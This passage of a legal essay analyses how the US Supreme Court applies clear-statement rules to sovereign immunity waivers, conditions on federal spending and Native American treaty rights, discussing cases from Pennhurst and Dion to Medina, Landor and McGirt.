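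*Atascadero* and *Dellmuth* were both disability cases. Eyer and Tani, in *Disability and the Ongoing Federalism Revolution*, argue that disability cases helped revive the Eleventh Amendment and then established the clear-statement rules protecting states. In the 1970s and 1980s, they write, the Court accepted arguments for state immunity in disability cases but not similar ones in school desegregation and sex discrimination cases. They argue that this happened partly because judges and the public did not notice the long association between "states' rights" and white supremacy when a case was about disability. They add that worries about state budgets seemed more pressing in disability cases, and that people who might have fought the new doctrines paid less attention.

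Eyer and Tani make only modest claims about what the justices intended, and they do not argue that the Court could not have changed direction without disability cases. That caution is sensible, because the 1973 case was about overtime pay, and the plaintiff in the 1987 case that expressly overruled part of *Parden* was an injured employee of the Texas highway department. But their account helps explain why so many of the people who lost most when the standard changed were disabled.

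### Which remedies a waiver covers

Even when a statute clearly allows a suit, the plaintiff may not be able to recover money, because the Court requires equally clear text for each remedy. A government may therefore have to change its conduct without owing damages for the harm it caused.

*Lane v. Peña* (1996) began when the United States Merchant Marine Academy dismissed James Lane, a first-year student, after he learned that he had diabetes. The Rehabilitation Act forbids disability discrimination in programs that federal agencies run, and a court ordered the academy to take him back. Lane also wanted damages. The Act's main provision on remedies covered recipients of federal money and any "Federal provider" of it, but not an agency running its own school. So Lane relied on the 1986 amendment that had overridden *Atascadero*. It gave plaintiffs the same remedies against a state as against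 "any public or private entity other than a State", and he argued that a federal agency is a public entity.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for seven justices, held that the amendment did not waive federal immunity clearly enough. Congress had written it to meet the Court's demand for clarity about state immunity. Under the ruling, a state academy that took federal money could owe damages for dismissing a diabetic student, but the federal academy could not.

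*FAA v. Cooper* (2012) concerned the meaning of "actual damages" in the Privacy Act of 1974, which lets people recover such damages from the government for intentional or willful violations. Stanmore Cooper, a pilot, had hidden his HIV infection from the Federal Aviation Administration but disclosed it to the Social Security Administration when he applied for disability benefits. Investigators from the two agencies compared records and discovered the concealment. Cooper sued under the Act, claiming humiliation and severe emotional distress but no financial loss.

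Lawyers sometimes use "actual damages" to mean any harm a plaintiff can prove, including distress, and sometimes to mean only financial loss. Because the case involved immunity, Justice Samuel Alito, writing for a majority of five, asked only whether the government's narrower reading was plausible. He concluded that it was and ruled against Cooper, without claiming that Cooper's reading was impossible. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that embarrassment is the harm a privacy violation usually causes, and that Congress had listed it in the Act among the harms agencies must guard against. Hers was probably the more natural reading of a privacy law, but under Alito's test the government could win without having the better reading.

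The wording in *Sossamon v. Texas* (2011) was broader still. Harvey Sossamon, a Texas prisoner, complained that his prison kept him from worshipping in its chapel. He sued under a federal law that protects prisoners' religious exercise in state prisons that take federal money, and that allows "appropriate relief against a government". Justice Clarence Thomas, for the majority, held that Texas had not clearly agreed to pay damages by taking the money, because what counts as appropriate depends on the context and here the defendant was a sovereign. (Funding statutes raise further questions about damages.)

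Nine years later, in *Tanzin v. Tanvir*, the Court interpreted the same phrase in a closely related statute. Several Muslim men sued federal agents personally, alleging that the agents had put them on the No Fly List for refusing to become informants. Thomas wrote again, this time for a unanimous Court, and held that "appropriate relief" included damages. He explained that the agents, unlike Texas, had no sovereign immunity. The two cases show the canon's effect unusually clearly, because the same justice read the same words and the main difference was whether the immunity rule applied.

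In *Cooper* and *Sossamon*, the Court resolved real doubt about the statutes in the government's favor because the defendant was a government. Those decisions are hard to reconcile with *United States Department of Agriculture Rural Development Rural Housing Service v. Kirtz*, in which the Constitutional Accountability Center, an advocacy group opposing the government in that case, maintains that the Court has simply read immunity statutes with the tools it uses for any other law. That fairly describes the *Kirtz* decision, where the definition left little room for doubt. The group makes a stronger argument that Congress is better placed than judges to weigh the protection of public money against people's interest in enforcing their rights.

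### Naming immunity outright

Congress included a waiver of sovereign immunity in the 1978 Bankruptcy Code, but the Supreme Court twice held that it did not cover money judgments, against a state in 1989 and against the United States in *United States v. Nordic Village* (1992). In an article published weeks after the second decision, Eskridge and Frickey cited it as a new super-strong rule for federal immunity. Congress rewrote the provision in 1994. Under the current text, sovereign immunity "is abrogated as to a governmental unit" for 59 listed sections of the Code. The revision settled the question of money judgments, but parties could still dispute which claims the provision covers and which governments count as governmental units.

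The first of these arguments reached the Supreme Court in *United States v. Miller* (2025). In 2014, two shareholders of All Resort Group, a failing transportation company in Utah, used about $145,000 of the company's money to pay their own federal income taxes. The company filed for bankruptcy three years later, and David Miller, the trustee, tried to get the money back. The Bankruptcy Code's own provision on fraudulent transfers covers only those made within two years before the filing. Miller therefore used section 544(b), which lets a trustee undo a transfer if an actual creditor could have undone it under some other law, and he chose Utah's fraudulent-transfer law. Outside bankruptcy, though, sovereign immunity would have blocked a creditor from suing the Internal Revenue Service under that law.

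Section 544 is on Congress's list, so everyone agreed that the court could hear Miller's claim. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, writing for eight justices, held that the waiver only gave the court power to hear the case. It did not change what Miller had to prove, so he still needed a creditor who could have won under Utah law. Justice Gorsuch dissented alone because he regarded immunity as a defense that Congress had taken away, not as part of what the trustee had to prove.

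Miller's best argument was that the majority had read the waiver to permit a suit that nobody could win. Jackson answered that trustees could still use a different part of section 544 against some federal tax liens, and could use 544(b) against states that had consented to such suits under their own laws. She relied mainly on the text, including a clause under which the waiver creates no claim "not otherwise existing", and added afterward that ambiguity about a waiver's scope favors the government. Miller would therefore probably have lost even without the canon.

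In *Lac du Flambeau Band v. Coughlin* (2023), the Supreme Court considered whether the Bankruptcy Code's term "governmental unit" includes a tribe. Brian Coughlin had borrowed $1,100 from a payday lender that belonged to a Chippewa band in Wisconsin. After he filed for bankruptcy, creditors had to stop trying to collect, but he alleged that this lender continued and caused him severe distress. The Code's definition does not mention tribes, but it lists the United States, states, municipalities, foreign states and others, and ends with "other foreign or domestic government".

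Jackson, writing for seven justices, held that "foreign or domestic" plainly covers every government. Gorsuch dissented again, arguing that tribes are neither, because they governed themselves before the United States existed and now have a status of their own within it. He pointed out that Congress names tribes when it wants to subject them to suit, and that the Court had never before found that a statute abrogated their immunity without naming them. Most readers would probably agree with Jackson, since a tribal government within the United States is hardly foreign. But the tribe had a good case by the standard the Court applied to Scanlon, because most readers would also have thought that "any recipient" included California's hospital.

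### Laws that take lawsuits for granted

Some statutes do not mention immunity or create a new claim against a government, but contain provisions that seem to assume people will sue one. In *Financial Oversight and Management Board for Puerto Rico v. Centro de Periodismo Investigativo* (2023), a nonprofit news organization sought documents from the board that Congress created in 2016 to supervise Puerto Rico's finances. The statute sends "any action against the Oversight Board" to federal court. The news organization argued that Congress would not have chosen a court for suits that immunity forbids.

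The justices assumed, without deciding, that the board shared whatever immunity Puerto Rico has. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for eight justices, explained that the provision had a use even if the statute did not remove the board's immunity. Other federal laws, such as the ban on job discrimination, strip governments of immunity, and suits against the board under those laws would need a court to hear them. The statute created no claim of its own against the board, so upholding immunity did not cancel anything Congress had authorized.

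Kagan applied the same reasoning three years later, in dissent, in *Exxon Mobil Corp. v. Corporación CIMEX, S. A. (Cuba)* (2026). The case arose from Fidel Castro's seizure of Exxon's refinery and more than a hundred service stations in 1960. The Helms-Burton Act of 1996 lets Americans sue "any person" who traffics in property that Cuba confiscated, and it defines "person" to include "any agency or instrumentality of a foreign state". Exxon sued Cuban state companies for more than $1 billion. The companies invoked the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, which makes foreign states and their companies immune unless one of its exceptions applies. The exceptions that might have helped Exxon require business activity or direct effects in the United States.

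By six votes to three, the Court held that the 1996 Helms-Burton Act had removed the companies' immunity by itself. Justice Brett Kavanaugh first applied *Kirtz*, finding that Congress had created a claim and had expressly applied it to government bodies. He added that the act also wrote the trade embargo against Cuba into law, which made it nearly impossible for a Cuban company to do the American business that the exceptions require. Congress had also provided for judgments against Cuban agencies and had given the president power to suspend the lawsuits, much as the State Department had decided questions of immunity before 1976. These provisions would be strange if the suits could hardly ever begin.

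Kagan, joined by Sotomayor and Jackson, thought the first step rested on a misreading of *Kirtz*. In that case, without a waiver, nobody could ever have sued a federal agency under the credit reporting law. The 1976 act, by contrast, already specifies when people can sue foreign companies. The embargo had always allowed some trade, and the trial judge had found that Exxon's case fit one of the 1976 act's exceptions to immunity. The Helms-Burton claim would also have plenty of use against private investors, whom Kagan considered its main target. She noted that the original bill would have amended the 1976 act to remove this immunity, and that Congress dropped the amendment after the Justice Department objected.

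Kavanaugh's account of what Congress wanted is persuasive, particularly about the embargo, but the rule is supposed to require more than that. In *Cooper*, a plausible narrower reading was enough to preserve the government's immunity, and Kagan's reading is at least plausible. Lawfare criticizes the decision for letting Congress remove a foreign state's immunity by implication, and warns that it makes foreign governments' assets in the United States less safe.

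Exxon may still never collect. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Says Helms-Burton Abrogates Foreign Sovereign Immunity* warns that plaintiffs face further obstacles to winning these cases and enforcing the judgments. A separate immunity protects foreign states' property from seizure, and Kagan argued that a plaintiff who cannot meet an exception for suing will not meet one for collecting either. The majority replied that a judgment could become collectible if the law or Cuba's government changed. It left open whether the act also removes the immunity of companies owned by other countries, although the definition of "person" covers them in the same words.

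## Conditions attached to federal money

The Constitution does not let Congress give direct orders to state governments, but Congress can offer them money with conditions attached. It used highway grants, for example, to get states to set a minimum drinking age of 21. The Supreme Court compares such an offer to a contract. A state that takes the money has to meet only the conditions it could knowingly accept, so Congress must state them unambiguously. The rule also covers private clinics and universities that take federal money, although they have no sovereign immunity.

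### A bill of rights without rights

The rule comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981). Pennhurst was a Pennsylvania institution for about 1,200 people with intellectual disabilities. Terri Lee Halderman, a resident, sued in 1974. After a 32-day trial, a federal judge found that staff often physically abused or drugged residents and that some residents' skills had deteriorated there, and nobody disputed these findings.

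An appeals court ordered sweeping changes under the Developmentally Disabled Assistance and Bill of Rights Act of 1975, a law that none of the lawyers had relied on until the court raised it. The Act gave states grants to improve care. In its "bill of rights", Congress declared that people with developmental disabilities "have a right to appropriate treatment", which should take place in the setting "least restrictive of the person's personal liberty".

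Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the majority, held that these words created no rights. Congress had called them "findings", but elsewhere in the Act it introduced requirements with the phrase "as a condition". The department that ran the program said it had no power to withhold money from a state that ignored the findings. Pennsylvania received only about $1.6 million in 1976, far too little to pay for what the appeals court required. Rehnquist concluded that Congress wanted to encourage better care rather than require it.

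He then supported this reading with the contract analogy. A state cannot knowingly accept a condition without knowing that the condition exists and what it requires, and nobody could say how much "appropriate treatment" would cost.

Justice Byron White, dissenting in part, pointed to another section, headed "Conditions for Approval". That section required each state to assure federal officials that it would protect disabled people's human rights "consistent with" the bill of rights. Rehnquist answered that the requirement covered only programs receiving money under the Act, and Pennhurst received none. Justice Harry Blackmun agreed that the appeals court had gone too far, but he would not treat the bill of rights as "politically self-serving but essentially meaningless language".

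White's cross-reference makes the case closer than Rehnquist acknowledged, but Pennsylvania would probably have defeated such a sweeping order even without a special rule. Rehnquist relied on committee reports, floor speeches and the department's views as well as the text. Later majorities kept his rule but became much less willing to look beyond the text, as had happened with state immunity.

### From duties to remedies

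In later cases the recipient's duty was often clear, and the parties argued about what the recipient owed for violating it. Many of the statutes did not mention damages. In 1979, the Court inferred from Title IX, the ban on sex discrimination in federally funded education, that victims could sue, and in 1992 it let them recover damages. Because the Court had inferred the right to sue, judges had no clause on remedies to interpret.

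*Barnes v. Gorman* (2002) used contract law to decide which remedies are available against recipients of federal money. Police in Kansas City arrested Jeffrey Gorman, who used a wheelchair, and he was badly hurt when he fell in a police van that was not equipped to carry him safely. A jury awarded him about $1 million in compensation and $1.2 million in punitive damages. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the Court that a recipient of federal money should expect any remedies named in the statute, plus "those remedies traditionally available in suits for breach of contract". Courts normally award compensation for breach of contract but not punitive damages, so Gorman lost the $1.2 million.

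A strict clear-statement rule would also have threatened Gorman's compensation, because Congress had not expressly provided for it. The contract analogy therefore partly helped him.

In *Arlington Central School District v. Murphy* (2006), Pearl and Theodore Murphy wanted their son's school district to pay for the consultant who had helped them win a special-education case against it. The statute let courts award successful parents "reasonable attorneys' fees as part of the costs", and a joint House and Senate committee had written that this phrase included experts' fees. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, rejected their claim because the test is "what the States are clearly told", and the text gave states clear notice only of attorneys' fees.

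Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg agreed that the Murphys should lose, but she thought the ordinary meaning of the text was enough to decide the case and objected to the majority's reliance on clear notice. Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, would have required clear notice of a program's main obligations but not of every detail about remedies. His distinction has some appeal, since a consultant's bill is unlikely to decide whether a state joins a national education program. But remedies can cost more than complying with the duty, a concern Scalia raised about punitive damages.

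### A refusal to provide an interpreter

Premier Rehab Keller, a physical therapy provider in Texas, refused Jane Cummings's request for a sign language interpreter at her sessions. Cummings is deaf and legally blind, and two federal laws barred Premier from discriminating against her because of her disability, since it accepted Medicare and Medicaid payments. In *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller, P.L.L.C* (2022), the Supreme Court considered whether she could recover damages for emotional distress. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller, P.L.L.C*, the trial judge had found that her only alleged injuries were humiliation, frustration and emotional distress.

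Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six justices, started from *Barnes*. The statutes did not specify remedies, so he asked what a business would expect to owe when it agreed to take federal money. He answered that it would expect the usual remedies for breach of contract. Those generally do not include damages for emotional distress, so he concluded that Premier had not agreed to pay them.

Cummings replied by pointing to an exception in contract law. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That Emotional Distress Damages Are Not Recoverable* explains that the exception covers agreements about personal matters, where a breach is particularly likely to cause serious distress. A botched funeral is a standard example. Roberts answered that *Barnes* had looked to the general rule and not to exceptions. Some courts also award punitive damages for unusual breaches of contract, but that had not helped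 Gorman in that case.

Breyer, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan, thought Roberts had chosen the wrong contracts for comparison. FBT Gibbons' *Court Limits Damages Recovery in Private Actions Under the Rehabilitation Act* summarizes his argument that most contracts are commercial, but distress is the most likely harm when someone breaks a promise not to discriminate. Breyer added that damages for distress, unlike punitive damages, compensate the victim.

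Breyer made the stronger argument about contract law. A lawyer advising an undertaker would look up the law on funerals rather than general contract law. Roberts's approach is easier for a business to apply, which is a reason to have a simple rule, but it isn't evidence of what Premier agreed to.

Cummings got nothing from the suit. She had also asked for a court order against Premier, but had already found treatment elsewhere. Other victims can still seek such orders, or compensation for financial losses. A clinic that humiliates a patient without costing her money may now owe her no damages under these laws. Stanmore Cooper, the pilot, lost a similar claim against the United States, but Premier was a private business.

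### Who can enforce the conditions

Even when a condition is binding, the person it benefits may be unable to sue. Plaintiffs often rely on section 1983, an 1871 civil rights law that allows suits against state and local officials who violate "rights" under the Constitution "and laws". In 1980, the Court held that "laws" includes ordinary federal statutes. Since 2002, it has allowed section 1983 suits to enforce a federal statute only if the statute unambiguously creates an individual right.

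Gorgi Talevski's family met that test in *Health and Hospital Corporation v. Talevski* (2023). They alleged that a publicly run Indiana nursing home had used drugs to restrain him and transferred him without proper notice. The federal nursing-home law required homes to protect residents' "right to be free from" unnecessary restraints. The notice provision appeared under "transfer and discharge rights", and both provisions were in a subsection on residents' rights. The Court found this language clear enough. It also refused to exempt spending laws from section 1983.

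The plaintiffs lost at the Supreme Court in *Medina v. Planned Parenthood South Atlantic* (2025). South Carolina had removed Planned Parenthood from its Medicaid program in 2018 because the organization performed abortions. Julie Edwards, a patient with diabetes, wanted to go there for other care. Medicaid requires a state's plan to provide that "any individual eligible for medical assistance" may obtain it from any qualified provider willing to treat them.

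Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for six justices, held that this wording benefited patients without giving them a right to sue. Congress had not used the word "right" in the provision, though it gave nursing-home residents "the right to choose a personal attending physician" in the same 1987 legislation that amended it. The provision also let states decide which felony convictions disqualify a provider, and Gorsuch doubted that Congress would create a right against the states and then let them limit it. The provision was number 23 in a list of 87 requirements for state plans, and he reasoned that if Edwards could sue over it, people could probably sue over many of the others.

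Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson replied in dissent that the provision specified what states must let individuals do, and that Congress had originally titled it "Free choice". Lower courts had found enforceable rights in only a handful of the other requirements. She also quoted the appeals court's objection to limiting Congress to "a thin thesaurus of our own design".

Halderman lost in *Pennhurst* even though the statute used the word "right", while the absence of that word counted against Edwards in *Medina*. These results are consistent if Congress must both name a right and make it binding. Gorsuch did not formally require the word in *Medina*, but he called the nursing-home law, which uses it, "the only reliable yardstick" for deciding whether a spending statute creates an enforceable right. A year earlier, in *Kirtz*, he had refused to require "magic words" before allowing suits against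 the United States.

Vasser (2026) argues that *Medina v. Planned Parenthood South Atlantic* misapplied precedent and departed from *Talevski*. Justice Gorsuch could fairly answer that *Talevski* itself called enforceable rights "atypical". But *Talevski* applied a general test to the nursing-home law, and *Medina* came close to treating that law as the test for other statutes.

As a result, the federal government has to enforce this condition, mainly by withholding money. Vladeck predicts in *166. Medina, 42 U.S.C. § 1983, and the Spending Clause* that it never will. Jackson observed that officials rarely cut Medicaid funds because doing so hurts patients. Gorsuch pointed to state procedures that let excluded providers appeal, and said Congress could rewrite the provision if these remedies were inadequate.

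### Whose notice counts

South Carolina kept taking federal money, and Jackson argued that it did so knowing patients might sue. The federal government had supported such suits in court briefs since 2005, and before 2017 every federal appeals court to consider the question had allowed them. In 1990, the Supreme Court had let hospitals enforce a similar Medicaid provision.

Gorsuch replied that only clear statutory language can give a state the necessary notice, because the government's views change between administrations. Requiring clear language protects states from guessing which interpretation will last. But in *Pennhurst*, Rehnquist had used the department's view as evidence that states did not know of a condition. It is hard to see why an agency's view should count only when it favors the state.

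The Court has also treated its own decisions as notice to funding recipients. In *Jackson v. Birmingham Board of Education* (2005), a basketball coach alleged that his school board had punished him for complaining about its treatment of the girls' team. Title IX does not mention retaliation, but the majority allowed his suit and held that earlier rulings had put the board on notice. In *Barnes* and *Cummings*, the Court likewise assumed that recipients know the general law of contract remedies, which judges developed and the statutes do not set out.

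If these laws were contracts, what both sides knew would matter. *Medina* cites an 1845 dispute over tolls on a federal road in Ohio, in which the Court looked to terms "well known" to the parties when they made their agreement. Edwards had a strong case under that standard.

Whoever sets a condition must also have the authority to set it. In 2018, a federal appeals court ruled that the president could not withhold grants from cities that limited their help with immigration enforcement, because Congress had not authorized him to do so. Clear wording would not have given him that authority. In September 2025, a federal judge in Rhode Island ruled for a group of states that challenged immigration conditions on disaster and security grants, in part because the terms were too vague.

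### Is a statute a contract?

Damon Landor, a Rastafarian, had not cut his hair for almost twenty years when he entered a Louisiana prison in 2020 with three weeks left to serve. He handed a guard a court decision protecting Rastafarian prisoners' hair. The guard threw it away, and officers then handcuffed him to a chair and shaved his head. He sued them personally under the prison religion law at issue in *Sossamon*, which allows "appropriate relief" against officials.

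In *Landor v. Louisiana Department of Corrections and Public Safety* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled against Landor, with Gorsuch again writing for six justices. The prison system had accepted federal money, but its officers had made no agreement with the federal government. Gorsuch reasoned that the power to spend does not include a power to regulate, so Congress could not make the officers liable without their consent. Otherwise, he warned, Congress could regulate anyone whose paycheck was partly funded by federal money.

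This goes further than a clear-statement rule. Gorsuch did not decide whether the text was clear, because no text would have been enough. Jackson pointed out in dissent that Congress had expressly included officials in the statute, and that the Court had allowed damages under the same words in *Tanzin*. Gorsuch suggested that Congress could require officers to sign separate agreements, or require states to pass their own laws allowing such suits. Jackson doubted that a signature would change much for officers who already knew the law when they took the job.

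She also quoted the Court's 1985 statement that funding laws "cannot be viewed in the same manner as a bilateral contract". Congress enacts them like other laws, and they can override conflicting state law, which a contract presumably could not do. Gorsuch himself had joined an opinion in *Cummings* that called the contract analogy imperfect.

The contract analogy explains why a state must be free to refuse the money and must know what it is accepting, but it is a poor guide to who can sue. Modern contract law often lets people enforce an agreement that others made for their benefit, which would have helped Edwards. But in *Medina*, Gorsuch wrote that federal funding agreements are in many respects more like treaties, which individuals generally cannot enforce.

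McConnell notes in *The Conditions of Federal Funding After Landor* that the reasoning in *Landor* applies well beyond prisons. Justice Jackson listed other laws that penalize individuals who work for recipients of federal money, including nursing-home employees who falsify patient assessments and hospital doctors who negligently violate emergency-care rules. The majority accepted that Congress may punish people who steal or corrupt federal funds, but these laws mostly protect patients, so their defenders may need another constitutional basis for them.

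## Treaty rights and other rights of Native American tribes

The United States made hundreds of treaties with Native American tribes before Congress ended the practice in 1871. A tribe typically gave up land and kept a smaller reservation, often with the right to hunt and fish there. Many of these promises are still law. Congress can end any of them by passing an ordinary statute, but courts require clear evidence that it has done so.

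### Why Congress can break a treaty

A treaty and a federal statute have equal rank in American law, so when they conflict, the later one prevails. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court confirmed that this rule applies to treaties with tribes. An 1867 treaty provided that the Kiowa and Comanche could not give up any of their common land unless three quarters of their adult men signed the agreement. In 1892, federal commissioners collected 456 signatures for an agreement to divide the reservation into individual plots and sell the rest, about two million acres, to the United States. By the Interior Department's later count, they were at least 23 signatures short. The tribes also complained that interpreters had misled them about the terms. Congress enacted an amended version of the agreement anyway, in a section added to a bill whose title mentioned only a reservation in Idaho.

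Lone Wolf, a Kiowa, sued to stop the sale and lost. Justice Edward White wrote that Congress had always held full authority over the tribes, and that requiring their consent could leave it powerless in an emergency. He said the Court had to presume that Congress had acted in good faith, and that anyone Congress had injured would have to ask it for help. According to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (2025), Kiowa landholdings fell by more than 90% between 1887 and 1934. In 1955, a federal commission awarded the Kiowa, Comanche and Plains Apache $2 million for land the government had taken illegally.

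Courts are now more willing to examine such dealings, and in 1980 the Supreme Court upheld compensation to the Sioux for the Black Hills. But money is usually the most a tribe can get once Congress has clearly ended a treaty right. The canons would not have saved the Kiowa reservation, because the 1900 act was explicit. They help tribes when a statute might end a right without mentioning it.

### Two canons that lawyers run together

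Courts apply two canons that protect tribes. They read unclear provisions in favor of tribes, and they require clear evidence that Congress meant to abrogate a treaty right before finding that it did. Suppose a federal law says that "no person may hunt swans." The law is unambiguous, so the first canon does not help a tribal hunter. But if a treaty protects hunting on the hunter's reservation, a court applying the second canon would still ask whether Congress meant to end that right.

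*Montana v. Blackfeet Tribe* (1985) is a standard source for the first canon. Montana taxed the tribe's royalties from oil and gas leases. A 1924 leasing law let states tax production "on such lands", but the tribe had issued its leases under a 1938 law that did not mention taxes. The 1938 law repealed only inconsistent earlier laws, so Montana argued that the 1924 permission survived and covered the tribe's leases.

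Justice Lewis Powell, writing for six justices of the Supreme Court, ruled for the tribe. He relied on the rule that courts interpret ambiguous provisions in favor of Indians, and on a separate clear-statement rule that states may tax Indians only when Congress has unmistakably agreed. He concluded that "such lands" meant land leased under the older laws. Justice Byron White argued in dissent that the phrase described a kind of land, which included the Blackfeet's land regardless of the law they had leased it under. White's reading was plausible enough that the canons probably affected the outcome.

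The first canon does not help a tribe if a court thinks the text is clear. In *Carcieri v. Salazar* (2009), the government wanted to hold land in trust for the Narragansett Tribe of Rhode Island under a 1934 law covering tribes "now under Federal jurisdiction". Turtle Talk's *Teachers Memorandum* (2023) explains that the government and the tribe took "now" to mean the time of the government's decision. The Court held that it meant 1934 and ruled against the tribe, which the government had formally recognized only in 1983.

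The second canon is stronger, as *Menominee Tribe of Indians v. United States* (1968) illustrates. An 1854 treaty gave the Menominee a reservation in Wisconsin "to be held as Indian lands are held". The Supreme Court later read those words to include hunting and fishing rights, although the treaty mentioned neither. In 1954, Congress passed a law to end federal supervision of the tribe, after which state laws would apply to its members "in the same manner as they apply to other citizens". Wisconsin began prosecuting Menominee hunters, and the tribe sued the United States for the value of the rights it had apparently lost.

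Justice William O. Douglas, writing for six justices, held that the tribe still had its treaty hunting and fishing rights. He would not treat the 1954 act as a "backhanded way" of abrogating a treaty, and he doubted that Congress would expose the government to a claim for compensation without saying so. He also relied on a second statute, Public Law 280, which extended Wisconsin's criminal law to the reservation but preserved those rights. Because the rights survived, the tribe received no compensation, but by then both it and the government were asking the Court to rule that way.

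Justice Potter Stewart, joined by Justice Hugo Black, objected that the majority had decided the act "does not mean what it says". He argued that the act made no exception for hunting laws and that Congress had declined to pass two bills that would have preserved the rights. Public Law 280 protected hunting only on reservations, he argued, and the tribe's reservation no longer existed. If Congress had taken the tribe's property, Stewart wrote, the government should pay for it.

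Stewart had the better reading of the text, so the canon very probably decided the case. The majority's best evidence from outside the statute was a remark by Senator Arthur Watkins, who had guided the bill through Congress. When the president signed the bill, Watkins said that it "in no way violates any treaty obligation with this tribe".

### Eagles and the test in *Dion*

Douglas did not explain exactly what evidence would be clear enough. The Eagle Protection Act makes it a crime to kill a bald or golden eagle without a permit. In 1974, a federal appeals court refused to apply it to a tribal member who had killed an eagle on his own reservation. According to the Animal Legal & Historical Center's *United States v. Jackie White* (1974), the court would not find that Congress had ended treaty hunting rights when the statute did not explicitly say so.

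Twelve years later, in *United States v. Dion* (1986), the Supreme Court reached the opposite result under the same statute. Dwight Dion, a member of the Yankton Sioux Tribe, faced charges for shooting eagles on the tribe's reservation in South Dakota. Both sides agreed that an 1858 treaty had left the tribe with the exclusive right to hunt there. The Court unanimously held that Congress had since taken away the right to hunt eagles.

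Justice Thurgood Marshall acknowledged that the Court had sometimes required an "express declaration" and had sometimes also looked at legislative history. He preferred explicit text because it makes Congress accountable, but he required only "clear evidence that Congress actually considered the conflict" between its plan and the treaty rights and chose to resolve it by ending those rights.

He began with the text. Since 1962, the act has allowed the Secretary of the Interior to permit the taking of eagles "for the religious purposes of Indian tribes". Such permits make little sense unless the act otherwise forbids Indians to take eagles.

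Marshall then reviewed how the permits got into the act. The original 1940 law protected only bald eagles and did not mention Indians. When Congress considered adding golden eagles, the Interior Department wrote to a House subcommittee about the birds' importance in tribal ceremonies and asked for an exception. The House committee adopted the department's draft and reprinted the letter. Its report also listed demand for ceremonial feathers among the threats to the golden eagle. Congress therefore knew what the ban would mean for tribes and chose permits over a general exemption.

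Dion suggested that the permits were for outsiders hunting on the tribes' behalf. Marshall found this "patronizing and strained" and noted that the department's first regulations gave permits only to individual Indians. Dion also cited a 1962 Interior Department memorandum stating that the act did not apply on reservations, but Marshall saw no sign that Congress had known about it.

A jury had convicted Dion under the Endangered Species Act of shooting four bald eagles. Whether that act ended his treaty right to hunt them was a harder question, because the act and its legislative history were largely silent on Indian hunting. Marshall avoided the question by reasoning that the Eagle Protection Act had already removed that right, so Dion had no treaty defense under either law.

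Under the immunity rule that the Court had adopted in *Atascadero* only a year earlier, the department's letter and the House report would have counted for nothing. The permit provision might have been enough without them, but the appeals court in 1974 had the same provision before it and ruled for the hunter. Because it admits legislative history, Marshall's test is closer to a strong rebuttable presumption than to a clear-statement rule. (When someone sues a tribe, courts apply the text-based immunity rule, as the Supreme Court did in *Coughlin*.)

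However, the test is demanding in one respect. A law against killing any eagle anywhere obviously covers Indians, but it does not show that anyone in Congress thought about treaties. Even evidence that Congress did think about them may not be enough. In 1954, the Menominee's lawyer warned congressional committees that the bill would abolish the tribe's hunting rights, so committee members knew of the conflict. It is harder to tell what they decided to do about it, since they left the text alone and Watkins then denied that the bill broke any promise.

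### When a territory becomes a state

The Supreme Court held in *Ward v. Race Horse* (1896) that Wyoming's admission to the Union had ended a tribe's treaty right to hunt on federal land there. New states join on an "equal footing" with the original ones, and the Court thought a state could not be equal if tribal hunters were exempt from its game laws.

Minnesota made the same argument in *Minnesota v. Mille Lacs Band of Chippewa Indians* (1999). The Chippewa had ceded land in an 1837 treaty but kept the privilege of hunting, fishing and gathering wild rice on it "during the pleasure of the President". Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for a five-justice majority, applied *Dion*. The 1858 act admitting Minnesota did not mention treaty rights, and the state could not point to any legislative history about them. O'Connor added that *Race Horse* rested on a false premise, because later cases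 had shown that a state can manage its wildlife while tribes keep treaty rights.

Chief Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting with three others, accused Justice O'Connor of overruling *Race Horse* without admitting it. He also relied on an 1855 treaty in which some of the Chippewa gave up "any and all right, title, and interest" in land in Minnesota or elsewhere. O'Connor answered that the negotiations had concerned the sale of land, not the hunting privilege. The treaty's broad language was not enough to end the privilege, just as general language had not been enough in *Atascadero*.

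The Court openly rejected what remained of *Race Horse* in *Herrera v. Wyoming* (2019). Wyoming had charged Clayvin Herrera, a member of the Crow Tribe, with hunting out of season in Bighorn National Forest. An 1868 treaty let the Crow hunt on "the unoccupied lands of the United States", as Justia's *Herrera v. Wyoming* (2019) recounts, but the state court held that this right had expired at statehood. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Herrera v. Wyoming*, the majority applied the *Dion* test to Wyoming's statehood act and found no clear evidence that Congress had considered the treaty.

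The Washington Times (2019) reported that Justice Neil Gorsuch gave the four liberal justices their fifth vote. The majority held that creating the forest had not made all of it "occupied". Wyoming could still try to show that the place where Herrera hunted was occupied, so the ruling did not guarantee that he would go free.

### Two cases from Oklahoma

A year later, Gorsuch wrote the opinion for another five-justice majority in *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020). An Oklahoma court had convicted Jimcy McGirt, a Seminole citizen, of sexually abusing a child. He argued that the state could not try him because the crime took place on the Creek reservation, where only the federal government may prosecute Indians for such crimes. Oklahoma replied that the reservation no longer existed.

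In the 1830s, the United States promised the Creeks a permanent home in what is now eastern Oklahoma. Around 1900, Congress divided the land into individual plots, abolished the tribe's courts and prepared to end its government, but it never passed a law dissolving the reservation. Gorsuch held that if Congress wants to break such a promise, it "must say so". The reservation therefore still existed, and it included most of Tulsa.

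Chief Justice John Roberts argued in dissent that the statutes, taken together, had ended the reservation, as officials and residents had understood for a century. Gorsuch answered that such history can clarify an unclear statute but cannot substitute for a statute. That makes *McGirt* stricter than *Dion*. Marshall would probably have considered the kind of evidence Roberts cited, though he might not have found it clear enough.

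In *Oklahoma v. Castro-Huerta* (2022), the Supreme Court reached the opposite result. Victor Manuel Castro-Huerta, a non-Indian, had severely neglected his Cherokee stepdaughter in a part of Tulsa within the Cherokee reservation. Federal prosecutors could charge him, and the Court had to decide whether Oklahoma could too. The relevant statute extends federal criminal law to Indian country without stating whether state law also applies.

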